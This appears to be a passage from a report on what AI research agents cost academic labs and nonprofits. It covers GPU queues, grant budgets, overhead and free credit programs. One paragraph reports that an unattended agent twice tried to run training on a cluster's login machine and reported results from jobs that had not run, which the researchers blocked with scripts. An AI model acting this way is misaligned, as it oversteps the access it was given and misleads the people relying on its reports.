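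Demand for GPU time is well above supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that startups requested more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could deliver about 12 million in that time if they ran nonstop, although the startups would presumably have spread their use over a longer period.

Other public centers mostly serve scientific computing. NERSC, a US Department of Energy center, offered up to 10,000 node-hours per project in its 2026 call for AI in science, which is up to 40,000 GPU-hours at four GPUs per node. NERSC wanted teams with proven results in deep learning for a scientific field. In Europe, the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which awards time through calls with different terms.

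### Access to university clusters

A university's own cluster is often the easiest place to start, but access varies widely. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 academic clusters. Ten serve only specific research groups, twelve require a peer-reviewed proposal, with exceptions for some internal users, and nine give access on a simple request. A nonprofit without a university partner may have no access to an academic cluster.

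Some institutions share their machines. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes an American network, led by the University of California San Diego, that had more than 1,400 GPUs on over 420 nodes in spring 2025. Users can list several acceptable GPU models, and the software runs the job on any that is free. An agent whose experiments also run on older chips could probably start them sooner than one that needs the newest chips.

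### Agents and job queues

Most university clusters schedule work in batches. A user requests a number of GPUs for a length of time, and the job waits until that many are free. This suits a person who submits a long job before going home, but it can hold up an agent that needs the result of a twenty-minute test before it can choose its next step.

Sheinberg and colleagues measured how long jobs waited to start on a university cluster with 319 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Over ten days in fall 2024, 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs. The median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several.

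If an agent runs one experiment at a time and each job waits two hours, 150 jobs would spend 300 hours, or 12.5 days, in the queue. At two days each, they would spend 300 days. The Dublin figures are consistent with the two-hour wait. The agent could use at most two GPUs, so 2,400 GPU-hours took at least 1,200 hours of training, which leaves about 300 hours of the ten weeks for queueing.

Waiting in a queue slows short experiments proportionally more than long ones. Each test in Anthropic's August study took about 1.6 agent-hours. If each had also waited two hours in a queue, five agents would have tested about 67 methods in 48 hours instead of 150. If each test had needed several GPUs and waited two days for them, the agents would have finished none in that time.

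Yet the GPUs in the cluster study were mostly idle. Average compute use was 29%, and half of the jobs averaged under 5%, because each job reserves a whole GPU even if it needs only a small part of one. Only about a fifth of the times users requested from the scheduler were within a factor of two of the actual running time, and a third of jobs hit their time limit.

Agents could estimate the running time of their jobs more accurately than people do. The Dublin agent had to record an expected running time before every submission, and it could base the estimate on a log of earlier runs. Accurate requests also help an agent's own jobs, because asking for too much time lengthens the wait, according to Sheinberg and colleagues.

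Another remedy is to submit several experiments together. If the Dublin agent had submitted its jobs in groups of five and each group had started at once, it would have waited 60 hours instead of 300. But a limit of two GPUs per user would have ruled that out. Safdar and Saadeldin also had a scientific reason to run one job at a time, since it showed which change had caused each result.

Unattended agents can cause trouble on a shared system. The Dublin agent twice tried to train a model on the login machine, which people use to connect to the cluster. It also sometimes mistook a queued job for a running one and interpreted results that didn't exist. The researchers fixed both problems with two small scripts. One blocked training outside the queue, and the other reported only whether a job was queued, running or finished. A group should have such scripts before it leaves an agent alone with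 a university account.

### The cost of waiting

An agent that stops after submitting a job uses no tokens until the job ends, but one that keeps checking the queue is billed for its whole context at each check. With 100,000 tokens of context on Opus 5.5, a check after the five-minute cache has expired costs 50 cents. Hourly checks during the 1,500 hours that the Dublin agent spent queueing and training would cost about $750, compared with $75 for waking it once at the end of each of the 150 jobs.

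If the token estimate is right, metered access is cheaper than a subscription for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for GPUs, unless the researcher also uses the subscription for other work. Ten weeks on a $200 monthly plan requires three payments, or $600, while 50 million tokens would cost at most $250 at the prices in the table.

A group can avoid the queue by renting a GPU or reserving one for a whole day, but then it pays for the GPU to sit idle while the agent reads and writes code. Human researchers leave GPUs idle too. *NotebookOS* (2025) found that GPUs reserved for interactive notebook sessions, in which a researcher runs code piece by piece, were idle over 81% of the time. At 19% use, a GPU that rents for $2 to $4 an hour costs about $11 to $21 per hour of use.

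Whether this matters depends on how long the experiments run. The Dublin agent was active for about 170 of its 1,680 hours, so holding two rented GPUs during that time would have added only $670 to $1,340. In the August study, an agent with its own GPU would have used it for training less than a third of the time. Five agents with a GPU each would need 240 GPU-hours over two days, costing $480 to $960. Sharing two GPUs would reduce that to 96 GPU-hours and $190 to $380, and the agents would only occasionally have to wait for one another.

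## Research grants and nonprofit budgets

Academic and nonprofit groups mostly pay for tokens and GPUs from grants meant mainly to employ people. A typical US grant for a computer science project provides $150,000 to $250,000 a year. Salaries, tuition and university overhead use up most of that, so a lab that wants to spend heavily on agents usually has to spend less on something else.

### What standard research grants pay

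NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, a call for computing proposals, lists the typical project budget as $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years. NSF discourages applicants from exceeding $300,000 in any one year and caps the whole project at $1 million. Grants in other fields tend to be at the lower end of the typical range for computing. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* estimates that the median research grant across the agency was $154,200 a year in fiscal year 2025 and the mean was $192,400. The average grant ran for three years, so a lab with a mean-sized grant had about $577,000 in total.

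Biomedical labs get more. R01s, the standard project grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and equivalent grants averaged $606,438 in 2024 and $664,005 in 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). The 2024 figure is the better guide to what a lab can spend in a year, because NIH usually pays a grant one year at a time but paid more grants upfront in 2025, which it says probably contributed to the higher average. The National Cancer Institute warns in *Number of RPG Awards* that its 2025 awards are not comparable with earlier ones, partly for this reason.

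In Europe, the European Research Council's (ERC) Starting Grants support early-career researchers. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists a maximum of €1.5 million over five years, or €300,000 a year. Applicants can request up to €1 million more for needs such as major equipment or access to large facilities, which suits buying a GPU server better than paying monthly token charges. For 2027, the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme* gives a budget of €594 million for an estimated 373 grants. The average is €1.59 million, so the ERC seems to expect most winners to receive close to the maximum and some to receive extra. According to UKRO, which advises British researchers on EU funding, any public or private research organization in an eligible country can host a grant, so a nonprofit that does research could qualify.

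British grants vary more. The median UKRI award in 2025–26 was £300,000 for the whole project, but that figure covers everything from fellowships to grants for businesses. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) puts the mean competitive grant in 2022–23 at £500,000. Standard research grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds most computer science, are much larger. In mid-2024, EPSRC listed 1,585 of them worth £2.01 billion in total, or about £1.27 million each. Its awards for new investigators averaged about £357,000.

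| Grant | Amount per year | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, all fields | $154,200 | Median, 2025 | NSF |
| NSF, computing | $150,000–250,000 | Typical range | NSF |
| NIH R01 or equivalent | $606,438 | Mean, 2024 | NIH |
| ERC Starting Grant | €300,000 | Maximum, without extra funding | CORDIS |
| UKRI, all awards | about £100,000 | Median award, assuming three years | UKRI |
| EPSRC standard research | about £320,000–420,000 | Mean award, assuming three to four years | EPSRC |

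### The chance of winning another grant

A lab whose current grant can't cover agents could apply for another, but the odds have worsened. NSF funded an estimated 18% of research proposals in 2025, so a lab would need to write between five and six on average to win one. NIH's success rate for R01-equivalent grants fell from 18.7% in 2024 to 13.0% in 2025, or nearly eight applications per award. NIH received 12% more applications that year. It also made 22% fewer new awards, partly because paying grants upfront leaves less money for others.

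NSF also made fewer computer science grants in 2026. AAU, an association of research universities, reported that summer that NSF's computing directorate had made 474 grants so far in the fiscal year, compared with an average of 838 by the same point in 2021–24. The directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences had made 38, compared with an average of 357. A social scientist who wants to use agents to re-analyze published studies may therefore find it harder to get a grant than to pay for the tokens.

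For fiscal year 2027, the administration has proposed cutting NSF's computing directorate by 63% and closing the social science directorate. NSF estimates that under this budget it would make 2,100 research grants, compared with 5,800 in 2025, and fund 7% of proposals. The median grant would be $20,900 a year larger, so the few labs that won grants would have more to spend on agents. Congress may not agree to the cuts. For 2026, it gave NSF $8.75 billion after the administration asked for $3.9 billion.

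In the UK, the number of awards fell from 7,606 in 2023–24 to 3,567 in 2025–26. UKRI attributes the fall partly to the government's spending cycle and to its own decision to commit less money upfront, so some of the fall may be temporary.

### A $200,000 grant, line by line

The table shows a budget for a hypothetical grant of $200,000 a year, which is in the middle of NSF's typical range for computing. The grant pays for two PhD students and one month of a professor's summer salary. The amounts are round-number assumptions, with overhead at 50% of everything except tuition. Many US research universities charge a somewhat higher overhead rate.

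| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Two PhD students, stipends and benefits | $88,000 |
| Professor, one month of summer salary and benefits | $20,000 |
| Travel and publication fees | $6,000 |
| Computing, software and supplies | $6,000 |
| Tuition for two students | $20,000 |
| University overhead | $60,000 |
| Total | $200,000 |

Without changing its budget, the lab can spend at most $6,000 a year on tokens, laptops and any rented GPUs combined. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents $3,000 in API credits to write one paper. Formalizing seven mathematics papers in Lean, as Soltani Moakhar and colleagues did, would have cost more than $6,000 at API prices.

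Cutting all travel and publication fees would double the token budget to $12,000. If the professor gave up the summer salary as well, the budget would reach $32,000, but the professor would have to work that month unpaid or find other work. To spend more than that on tokens, the lab would have to fund one fewer student.

One student costs the grant $76,000 a year: $44,000 for the stipend and benefits, $10,000 for tuition and $22,000 for overhead. If the lab spent that money on tokens instead, it would get about $50,700 of model use, because the university charges overhead on tokens too. It would also lose half of its student researchers.

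If a lab with a larger grant, such as an average-sized R01, put the same 3% into computing and supplies, it would have about $18,000 a year. But biology labs also buy reagents and run instruments, so a biologist may have no more to spend on tokens than a computer scientist.

### Overhead on a token bill

Overhead pays for buildings, libraries, administration and other costs that a university can't easily assign to one project. US universities negotiate a rate with the federal government and apply it to most direct costs of a grant. The standard base for that rate excludes tuition and equipment but generally includes services, such as API usage.

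At an indirect cost rate of 50%, $10,000 of tokens uses $15,000 of the grant. Equipment is exempt from indirect costs, which favors buying hardware over renting a model. A $40,000 GPU server normally counts as equipment and uses $40,000 of the grant, while $40,000 of tokens uses $60,000. A lab that could do the same work with an open-weight model on its own server would save the $20,000 difference, but it would have to run the server itself.

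Some universities waive overhead on cloud computing, and a lab should ask whether the waiver covers model APIs. Federal policy could also change overhead rates. In 2025, NIH tried to cap overhead on its grants at 15%, but the courts blocked it. Under that cap, $10,000 of tokens would use $11,500 of grant money.

ERC grants include overhead at a flat 25% of most direct costs, so €10,000 of tokens takes €12,500 from the grant. British universities calculate overhead mainly from the time researchers spend on a project, so a token bill adds little or no overhead. However, UKRI normally pays only 80% of a project's full cost, so the university has to find £2,000 of a £10,000 token bill elsewhere.

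### A lab that spent $100,000 on AI

James Zou, a professor of biomedical data science at Stanford, spent $100,000 in one year on access to AI models for his lab, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's account of a *Nature* article. He compared this to the annual cost of a postdoctoral researcher and considered the expense worthwhile.

With 50% overhead, a bill of that size would take $150,000 from a federal grant. That is about a quarter of an average R01, but 97% of the median NSF grant. A lab with only one such NSF grant could not spend as much as Zou's and still pay its staff, while a lab with several large grants could budget for the bill as it would for one more member.

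The amount available per person also depends on the size of the lab. A total of $100,000 is $10,000 each for ten people, or $4,000 each for 25. Two students sharing a token budget of $6,000 have $3,000 each, which is not far below the second figure. They are much worse off if they want to do one large run, because a big lab can put several people's allowances for the year into a single project.

Il Sole 24 Ore describes a growing divide between large American labs, which can treat AI as an ordinary expense, and students, independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries, who may have to use weaker models. It cites a preprint that found weaker models can need more tokens to produce comparable results, which would offset some of the savings. The divide also exists within rich countries, where an NSF-funded computer scientist and an NIH-funded biologist at the same university may have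 very different budgets.

### Dividing money between tokens and people

Zou compares a postdoc, at about $100,000 a year, with the same amount of model use. Universities charge overhead on both. A lab that gives up the postdoc to pay for model use also loses about 2,000 hours a year in which to check what the agents produce, and checking is often a larger expense than the model use itself.

If people check every output, the lab should divide its money so that it has neither unread results nor idle reviewers. The share for tokens is then

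token share = cost per attempt ÷ (cost per attempt + hours of checking × hourly wage)

The next table applies this to costs from the earlier sections. It assumes three days to check one of the Purdue papers and two days to grade one of the NeurIPS papers.

| Output | Model cost | Token share at $50 an hour | Token share at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run with a one-hour check | $10 | 17% | 6% |
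| Purdue paper, subscriptions | $15 | 1% | less than 1% |
| Purdue paper, API prices | $283 | 19% | 7% |
| NeurIPS paper, Claude Opus 4.8 | about $1,200 | 60% | 33% |

If each paper costs as much as the Purdue papers at API prices, and the people checking them earn $50 an hour, a lab with $100,000 would get the most checked papers by spending about $19,000 on tokens and $81,000 on people. It would end up with 67. Spending the whole $100,000 on tokens would produce about 350 papers but leave no money to check them.

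Tokens make up a larger share of the cost when software does most of the checking. In the earlier example, where an automatic test left people only 20 of 100 outputs to check, tokens were half the cost. For a Lean proof of a known conjecture, they can be nearly all of it. Zou's level of spending therefore makes most sense for a lab that has a reliable test for its problems or already has enough people to read the results.

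The formula also leaves out everything else researchers do. Students choose questions, run experiments that agents can't, and learn to become scientists, and governments fund them partly for that training. A lab that replaced a student with $50,700 of tokens would lose this work and training, and probably the person best able to notice an agent's mistakes.

### Nonprofit budgets

AI safety nonprofits depend heavily on private funders, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund also supports individual researchers, and the UK AI Security Institute funds outside work through its Alignment Project. Groups funded this way pay no tuition and usually have much lower overhead than a university, but they often pay higher salaries.

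For example, each researcher at the four-person nonprofit described at the start costs $100,000 to $300,000 a year, at $50 to $150 an hour. If rent, administration and travel add a quarter to the cost of the four researchers, the group needs between $500,000 and $1.5 million a year.

A $100,000 token bill would raise the smaller budget by 20% and the larger by about 7%. That is the cost of one of the four researchers at the lower salary, or a third of the cost of one at the higher salary. Groups that pay higher salaries therefore have more reason to buy tokens, as long as the agents do work that staff would otherwise have done.

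Many nonprofits have no guaranteed income beyond their current grants, so they also watch how many months their savings will last. With $500,000 in the bank, the cheaper group can operate for 12 months. Spending another $100,000 a year on tokens shortens that to 10 months. If the group's next funding decision is a year away, its savings would run out two months before the decision.

A nonprofit can stop buying tokens in a day, while hiring another researcher takes months and creates an obligation that is painful to end. A group that expects its funding to vary may reasonably prefer $50,000 of model use this year to half of a new salary, even if the person would be somewhat more productive.

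Grant restrictions may prevent a group from spending $300,000 awarded for one study on agents for another. General support, which a nonprofit can use for anything within its mission, is much better suited to agent costs that shift between projects. A group that has both kinds of funding should keep some of the general support for model use.

### Whether a grant can pay for tokens

Federal grants can generally pay for tokens when a project needs them. The Uniform Guidance, the US government's cost rules for federal grants, requires a direct cost to be reasonable and necessary for the project. The recipient also has to show that the cost belongs to that grant and treat similar costs the same way elsewhere. Individual funders and universities can add stricter rules.

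Metered use meets these conditions fairly easily. A lab can create a separate API key for each grant and use the provider's records to see what each project spent. The invoice then works like a bill for cloud computing. If the lab uses one key for everything, it is hard to prove which grant to charge.

Subscriptions are harder to justify. A researcher with a $200-a-month plan might use it for two grants, a lecture and private email. If 60% of the use was for one grant and 40% for another, the lab could charge $120 to the first and $80 to the second, but it would need some record to support the split. A university may also regard a general chatbot as office software, which overhead already covers. In that case, it can't charge a chatbot subscription directly to a grant just because one lab has run short of money. A plan that a lab uses only to run one project's agents is much easier to justify.

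Grants normally pay for costs that arise during the project and benefit it, so a lab with $20,000 left in the last month can't spend it on API credit for the next project. Even credit bought in good faith can cause problems if some is left when the grant ends. Labs can avoid this by buying small amounts of credit regularly.

The university's purchasing office may also need to approve the provider's data terms, and it may require a contract or competing quotes for purchases above a certain amount. If that limit is $10,000, a lab that spends $2,000 a month stays below it on every invoice but spends $24,000 in a year, which the university may treat as one purchase. Splitting an order to stay under the limit is usually against the rules, so it is safer for the lab to estimate the annual total and get approval once.

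Private funders set their own terms, so a nonprofit should list model use in its application. A line such as "API use for research agents, $15,000" lets the funder object before the nonprofit spends the money. The nonprofit can also cite that line if an accountant later asks why a safety project has a large software bill.

### Budgeting for a cost that varies

Unlike a salary, which is nearly the same every month, token use can multiply when a project changes. As the first section showed, a run budgeted at $7.38 can cost $41. If the lab with the $200,000 grant had planned to spend $6,000 on such runs, it would need about $33,300 instead. With overhead, the lab would spend $50,000 of the grant on them rather than $9,000, and the $41,000 difference is more than half the cost of a student.

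The grant doesn't increase to cover this. US recipients can usually move some money between budget lines without asking the funder, within limits that depend on the award. But the lab in the example has only $6,000 of travel and publication money to move before it has to take from someone's pay. It would have to stop the runs or reduce their number by more than 80%.

A lab can limit the risk of overspending by releasing its token budget in stages. With $6,000 for the year, it might release $1,000 for a test in the first quarter and $1,000 in each of the other three, keeping $2,000 for reruns if reviewers ask for changes. If the test shows that runs cost five times as much as planned, the lab still has $5,000 and can choose a smaller question.

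How a funder pays also affects how freely a lab can spend. When NIH pays a grant upfront, the lab can start an expensive agent project in the first year without waiting for the next installment, though it will have less for later years. Lump sums are even more flexible, since the funder pays an agreed amount for the work instead of reimbursing each expense. The ERC pays lump sums for its Proof of Concept grants, which help its existing grantees develop their results toward practical use. These grants provide €150,000 for 18 months, according to the University of South Bohemia. If tokens cost more than expected, the recipient doesn't have to justify the overrun to the funder, but it still has to finish the work with the remaining money.

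## Free access and API credit programs

A lab with $6,000 a year for computing may be able to run more work if model developers give it free access. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programs for outside researchers. The form of access matters because a plan that suits a person asking questions all day may reach its usage limit within hours when an agent runs unattended.

### Subscriptions, credits and institutional access

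A free subscription has usage caps like a paid one. It may include a coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The autoformalization researchers left Claude Code running for up to 23 hours at a time. Connecting other software to a subscription is harder. OpenAI bars ChatGPT subscribers from extracting data automatically or through a program, so a script that sends 10,000 test questions to ChatGPT and saves the answers would probably break the rules.

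API credit is a grant of metered model use. It works with a group's own agent software, has no weekly cap and covers runs of any length until it is used up or expires. This makes it better suited than free access to long unattended runs, leaving aside how much use each provides per dollar of list price.

Universities also negotiate access for their staff, on widely varying terms. Stanford University gives most users a free ChatGPT tier comparable to a $20-a-month plan and sells one comparable to the $200 plan. The few people who need more can use Stanford's API gateway. Harvard University's ChatGPT license doesn't include API keys, so researchers must request them through a separate platform. The University of Illinois' *generative AI, ChatGPT EDU, Licensing* lists unlimited use of a fast model in the base license, but Codex and models that reason at length require purchased credits. According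 to Michigan State University's *Generative AI Platforms*, Codex use there draws on credits only after a user passes the five-hour or weekly limit.

Those credits may be shared across the whole campus. Taylor (2026), writing for users at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, describes a shared pool with no individual cap. When the pool is empty, advanced features pause until it refills. An agent running over a weekend could use up credits colleagues need, or stop before finishing because others had emptied the pool.

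Some institutions deal directly with the developers. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) lists 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners in the company's credit program. OpenAI has a $50 million initiative for research institutions and works with the US Department of Energy to bring its models to national laboratories. A nonprofit with four researchers is unlikely to get such an agreement on its own.

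### ChatGPT for Academic Researchers

OpenAI announced its largest program for academics in July 2026, with a target of 100,000 researchers by the end of 2027. An approved researcher could invite four collaborators from the same institution, and all five got a year of ChatGPT with roughly the limits of the $200-a-month Pro plan. The package included Codex but, as The New Indian Express reports, no API credits.

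OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications in the first wave, representing up to 65,000 seats. OpenAI had planned to start with 10,000 seats and chose a lottery to fill them. If every team wanted five seats, only 2,000 teams could win, or about 15% of applicants. That success rate is slightly lower than the rate for NSF grants in 2025, but the application takes far less work.

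On 16 November, OpenAI doubled the target to 200,000 researchers and made each award much smaller. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* promises 50,000 new grants on a first-come, first-served basis, with ChatGPT Plus for the recipient and up to two collaborators. Applications opened a week later, or on 30 November in India, according to NDTV (2026). At list prices, the two versions are worth

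July: 5 seats × $200 × 12 months = $12,000 per team

November: 3 seats × $20 × 12 months = $720 per team

A full team therefore gets 94% less at list prices. The value of the whole program has probably also fallen, despite the higher target. A year of Pro for 100,000 people would have been worth $240 million. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that 20,000 researchers had joined by November. If they all have Pro for a year and another 180,000 people get Plus, the total is about $91 million. OpenAI's own costs are surely lower than these list values.

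OpenAI says it made the switch because most participants' use would have fitted within Plus limits. This is plausible, since most scientists use ChatGPT for short tasks. OpenAI estimates that even among the heaviest fifth of users in each field, only about 7% of requests were for work that would take a person four hours or more. But researchers who run agents for days are among the exceptions. In April, the $200 plan allowed 20 times as much use as Plus, so the July team had about 33 times the capacity of a November team.

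OpenAI also surveyed 251 pilot participants, who estimated that the same work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI. The survey had no comparison group, and the respondents had received a free product from OpenAI. The estimate also covers everything they used ChatGPT for, so it is weak evidence about agents.

Only research faculty and postdocs at eligible academic institutions can apply to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Applicants need a relevant publication from the past three years in one of seven fields, including computer science, mathematics and biology. PhD students can join only as collaborators. The field requirement probably rules out a law professor who studies AI regulation, though a computer scientist who studies AI safety could qualify.

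Independent researchers and nonprofit staff who don't hold an academic post are not eligible for the program. They can't join as collaborators either, because each collaborator needs an email address from an academic institution. The safety nonprofit described at the start can use the program only if someone there also holds a university position.

### Credits for safety research

Safety researchers outside universities have a better chance with OpenAI's older and much smaller Researcher Access Program. As of June 2026, the program offered up to $1,000 in API credits for work on the responsible use of AI, including alignment, misuse and economic effects (*Researcher Access Program application*). The credits work with any of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with limited money and institutional support, and the published terms don't require a university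 post.

However, $1,000 pays for only about 67 of the 200-call runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, and it is less than either Opus 4.8 agent spent on a rejected NeurIPS paper. The process is also slow for a grant of this size, because OpenAI reviews applications every three months and then takes four to six weeks to add the credits. A researcher who applies in early January might start work in late April or May. The credits expire after a year, and OpenAI doesn't extend or renew them.

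Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives API credits for research on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority. The credits cover its standard models but not the Claude app or unreleased models. Applicants with pilot data can ask for a specific sum. Each $1,000 would buy about 135 of the 200-call runs on Claude Opus 5.5.

Fellowships can provide much more. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays engineers and researchers to work with the company's mentors on its priority safety questions, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. According to the funding directory Granted, each four-month fellowship includes about $60,000 for computing, on top of a stipend. This may be the largest award open to someone with no employer. But fellows work on the company's questions, so the money doesn't support an outside group's existing project.

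American groups can also request OpenAI and Anthropic credits through NAIRR. Google offers academics credits for its cloud services and Gemini models. A lab should confirm the current amount and eligibility before budgeting for these credits.

### Anthropic's programs for scientists

In August, Anthropic opened 10,000 seats on its *Claude Team plan for scientists*, a discounted plan for research teams. Standard seats are free for a year, and Premium seats, with five times the usage limits, cost $15 a month. Both include Claude Code. Unlike OpenAI's academic program, the plan is open to nonprofit as well as academic research groups.

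The applicant must be the head of the lab and belong to an accredited university or a nonprofit research institution, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic abre 10.000 cupos gratuitos y rebajados de Claude para científicos*. Independent researchers do not meet these requirements. Eligible fields include computer science, so a technical AI safety nonprofit has a reasonable case, though Anthropic has sole discretion over who qualifies. Each lab can have one plan with up to 25 seats.

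For the four-person nonprofit, Premium seats would cost 4 × $15 × 12 = $720 a year. If a Premium seat allows about as much use as Claude's $100-a-month individual plan, the four seats would be worth $4,800 a year. Four Standard seats would be free and, on the same basis, worth about $960 a year.

The AI for Science program gives larger awards as API credits, up to $50,000 per project according to Diario TI. Anthropic accepts applications from academia and nonprofits, and under its February 2026 rules, it selects projects on the first Monday of each month. It chooses the highest-scoring applications after checking for biological risks. The program has focused on biology, so a study of deceptive behavior in language models would probably fit the safety program better. Biologists have to use Anthropic's Opus models for some tasks because the company limits professional biology work on its stronger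 models.

Anthropic also makes awards through special calls. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workspace built specifically for researchers* describes one that closed in July and offered up to 50 projects as much as $30,000 each.

A lab should ask before relying on both a discounted plan and a credit award. The plan's terms don't allow it to be combined with another credit program unless Anthropic says otherwise at sign-up, but Diario TI reports that projects that need more than their seats provide can apply separately to AI for Science.

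| Program | Award | Duration | Models | Usage limits | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, July | 5 seats | 12 months | OpenAI's frontier models in ChatGPT and Codex | Pro level | Lottery |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, November | 3 seats | Up to 12 months | OpenAI's frontier models in ChatGPT | Plus level | First come, first served |
| OpenAI Researcher Access | Up to $1,000 in API credits | 12 months, no renewal | All public models | Ordinary API limits (assumed) | Review every three months |
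| Anthropic External Researcher Access | API credits | Set by the award | Standard models | Ordinary API limits (assumed) | Priority safety topics |
| Claude Team plan for scientists | 1–25 seats, free or $15 a month | 12 months | Claude models in the Team plan | Premium has 5 times the Standard limits | Verification, while seats last |
| AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in API credits | Months | Standard models | Ordinary API limits (assumed) | Monthly, by score |

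API spending limits can matter as much as the size of the award. If Anthropic's ordinary limits apply to donated credit, a new account limited to $500 a month would need more than eight years to spend $50,000. A group should request a higher limit along with the credits.

### Agent-hours per award

The next table converts each award into agent-hours at three hourly rates, from Anthropic's August study, Anthropic's April study and OpenAI's internal use. A pilot is about 30 agent-hours, a project is 800 (the amount used in the April study), and a year's program is 2,000.

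Subscriptions have no token balance, so the table estimates their value from usage. On a $200 Claude plan, the autoformalization project used tokens worth about $1,333 a month at current Opus 5.5 prices. The table assumes that OpenAI's $200 plan allows the same amount, a Plus seat a twentieth of it, and a Claude Premium seat half. These values are rough, and a team would get them only by using every seat heavily all year.

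| Award | Value at API prices | Hours at $4 | Hours at $22 | Hours at $38 | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access | $1,000 | 250 | 45 | 26 | A pilot, except at $38 |
| Three Plus seats | about $2,400 | 600 | 109 | 63 | A pilot |
| Claude Science call (closed) | $30,000 | 7,500 | 1,364 | 789 | A year at $4, a project at $22 |
| Four Claude Premium seats | about $32,000 | 8,000 | 1,455 | 842 | A year at $4, otherwise a project |
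| AI for Science | $50,000 | 12,500 | 2,273 | 1,316 | A year, or a project at $38 |
| Anthropic fellowship | about $60,000 | 15,000 | 2,727 | 1,579 | A year's hours in four months, or a project at $38 |
| Five Pro seats (July) | about $80,000 | 20,000 | 3,636 | 2,105 | A year |

The $22 rate includes some model training, which API credits don't cover, so a group with an AI for Science award would still have to find GPUs.

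On these assumptions, one Plus seat supports about 17 agent-hours a month at $4 an hour, or about four hours a week. A single 48-hour run like those in Anthropic's August study would use nearly three months of that seat's allowance. The seats are useful for reading papers, fixing code, and running agent tasks that finish in an afternoon.

If Anthropic accepts the safety nonprofit, $720 of Claude Premium seats could be the best bargain available to it. One OpenAI credit award would also let the group test OpenAI's models on a small scale.

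Free credits are worth more to a university lab than their face value, because a lab buying the same tokens with a federal grant would also pay overhead on them. Credits don't cover the cost of having people check the output, but OpenAI has donated $5 million, partly for this purpose, to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians examine and build on results produced by AI.

### Dependence on donated access

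Some critics think these programs will weaken outside research in the long run. Unnamed analysts in IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists Is a Quiet Land Grab* describe OpenAI's program as a way to tie scientists to its products before rivals can make the same offer. The concern is more serious for safety research, where researchers often study the donor's own models.

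Awards may not be renewed on the same terms, or at all. OpenAI switched new awards from Pro to Plus less than four months after it launched the program. Earlier awards keep their original terms, but when the year ends, five Pro seats will cost $12,000 a year, twice the annual computing budget of the lab in the previous section. The discounted Claude seats renew at whatever price then applies. A lab that plans a three-year project around free access may have to shrink it after the first year.

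Developers also influence what people study. Anthropic gives safety credits for topics it considers important, and in July it opened a special call for research on rare diseases (Anthropic, 2026). Even a developer that never rejects critical proposals can have this effect, because small groups will study other topics less if they can afford to run agents only on the topics it supports.

A safety group also has to follow the donor's rules while it looks for failures in the donor's models. Research on jailbreaks, for example, involves sending harmful requests. OpenAI requires grantees to obey its ordinary usage policies and lets safety researchers appeal if it suspends their accounts by mistake. Until the appeal succeeds, a suspended group may have no access to either the model it studies or the agents it uses to study it.

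Lock-in is partly habit. After a year, a lab's instructions, scripts and cost estimates fit one company's tools, and changing provider means repeating the pilot. Free access also omits things some researchers want more than tokens. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) notes that OpenAI's program doesn't provide model weights or training data, which people who study AI have asked for. These researchers argue that limited access makes independent evaluation harder, while OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting the weights helps prevent misuse.

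These incentives are real, but IBTimes UK doesn't give an example of a gift that changed a research finding. Paying customers face many of the same problems. Anthropic changed its paid plans several times in 2026, and buying tokens doesn't give anyone access to the weights. With a gift, however, the developer also chooses who gets it, which could make a researcher who needs another award next year more cautious about publishing a damaging result.

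Supporters can reply that without these programs many researchers would have no access. OpenAI's 50,000 new grants are more than eight times the number of research grants NSF made in 2025, and the pilot already had participants in 33 countries. A researcher in a country with little public funding may have no independent source of money.

OpenAI's largest program is for faculty and postdocs at research universities, who are also the most likely to have grants. The two smaller credit programs best fit independent safety researchers, but OpenAI's gives at most $1,000. Anthropic's discounted seats are available to nonprofits, but not to people who work alone.

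A group can accept free access and still limit its dependence on the donor. It could use donated credits for pilots and literature reviews, and pay for the runs behind any claim about the donor's models. It could also study one company's models with agents that run on another's. If the group names the donor and the size of the gift in its papers, as it would for a cash grant, readers can take the connection into account.

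## Whether falling prices and open-weight models close the gap

A group that loses its free access after a year may find that the same work has become much cheaper. How much cheaper depends on which of three prices applies. The first is the price per token, which providers use to calculate the bill. The second is the price of a fixed level of performance, such as 75% on a particular test, using the cheapest model that reaches it. The third is the price of running the best available model on the hardest task it can do. In recent years, the token price of a given model has fallen slowly, the price of fixed performance has fallen very fast, and the price of the best performance has risen.

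### The price of a token

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived pricing pages. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given model fell only about 7% a year. A group that keeps one model throughout a project, so that its results stay comparable, can therefore expect to save little from price cuts.

Most of the change comes from new models, which tend to enter at prices close to those of the models they outperform. To measure this, Zhu estimated a capability score for each model from its benchmark results and fitted

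log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

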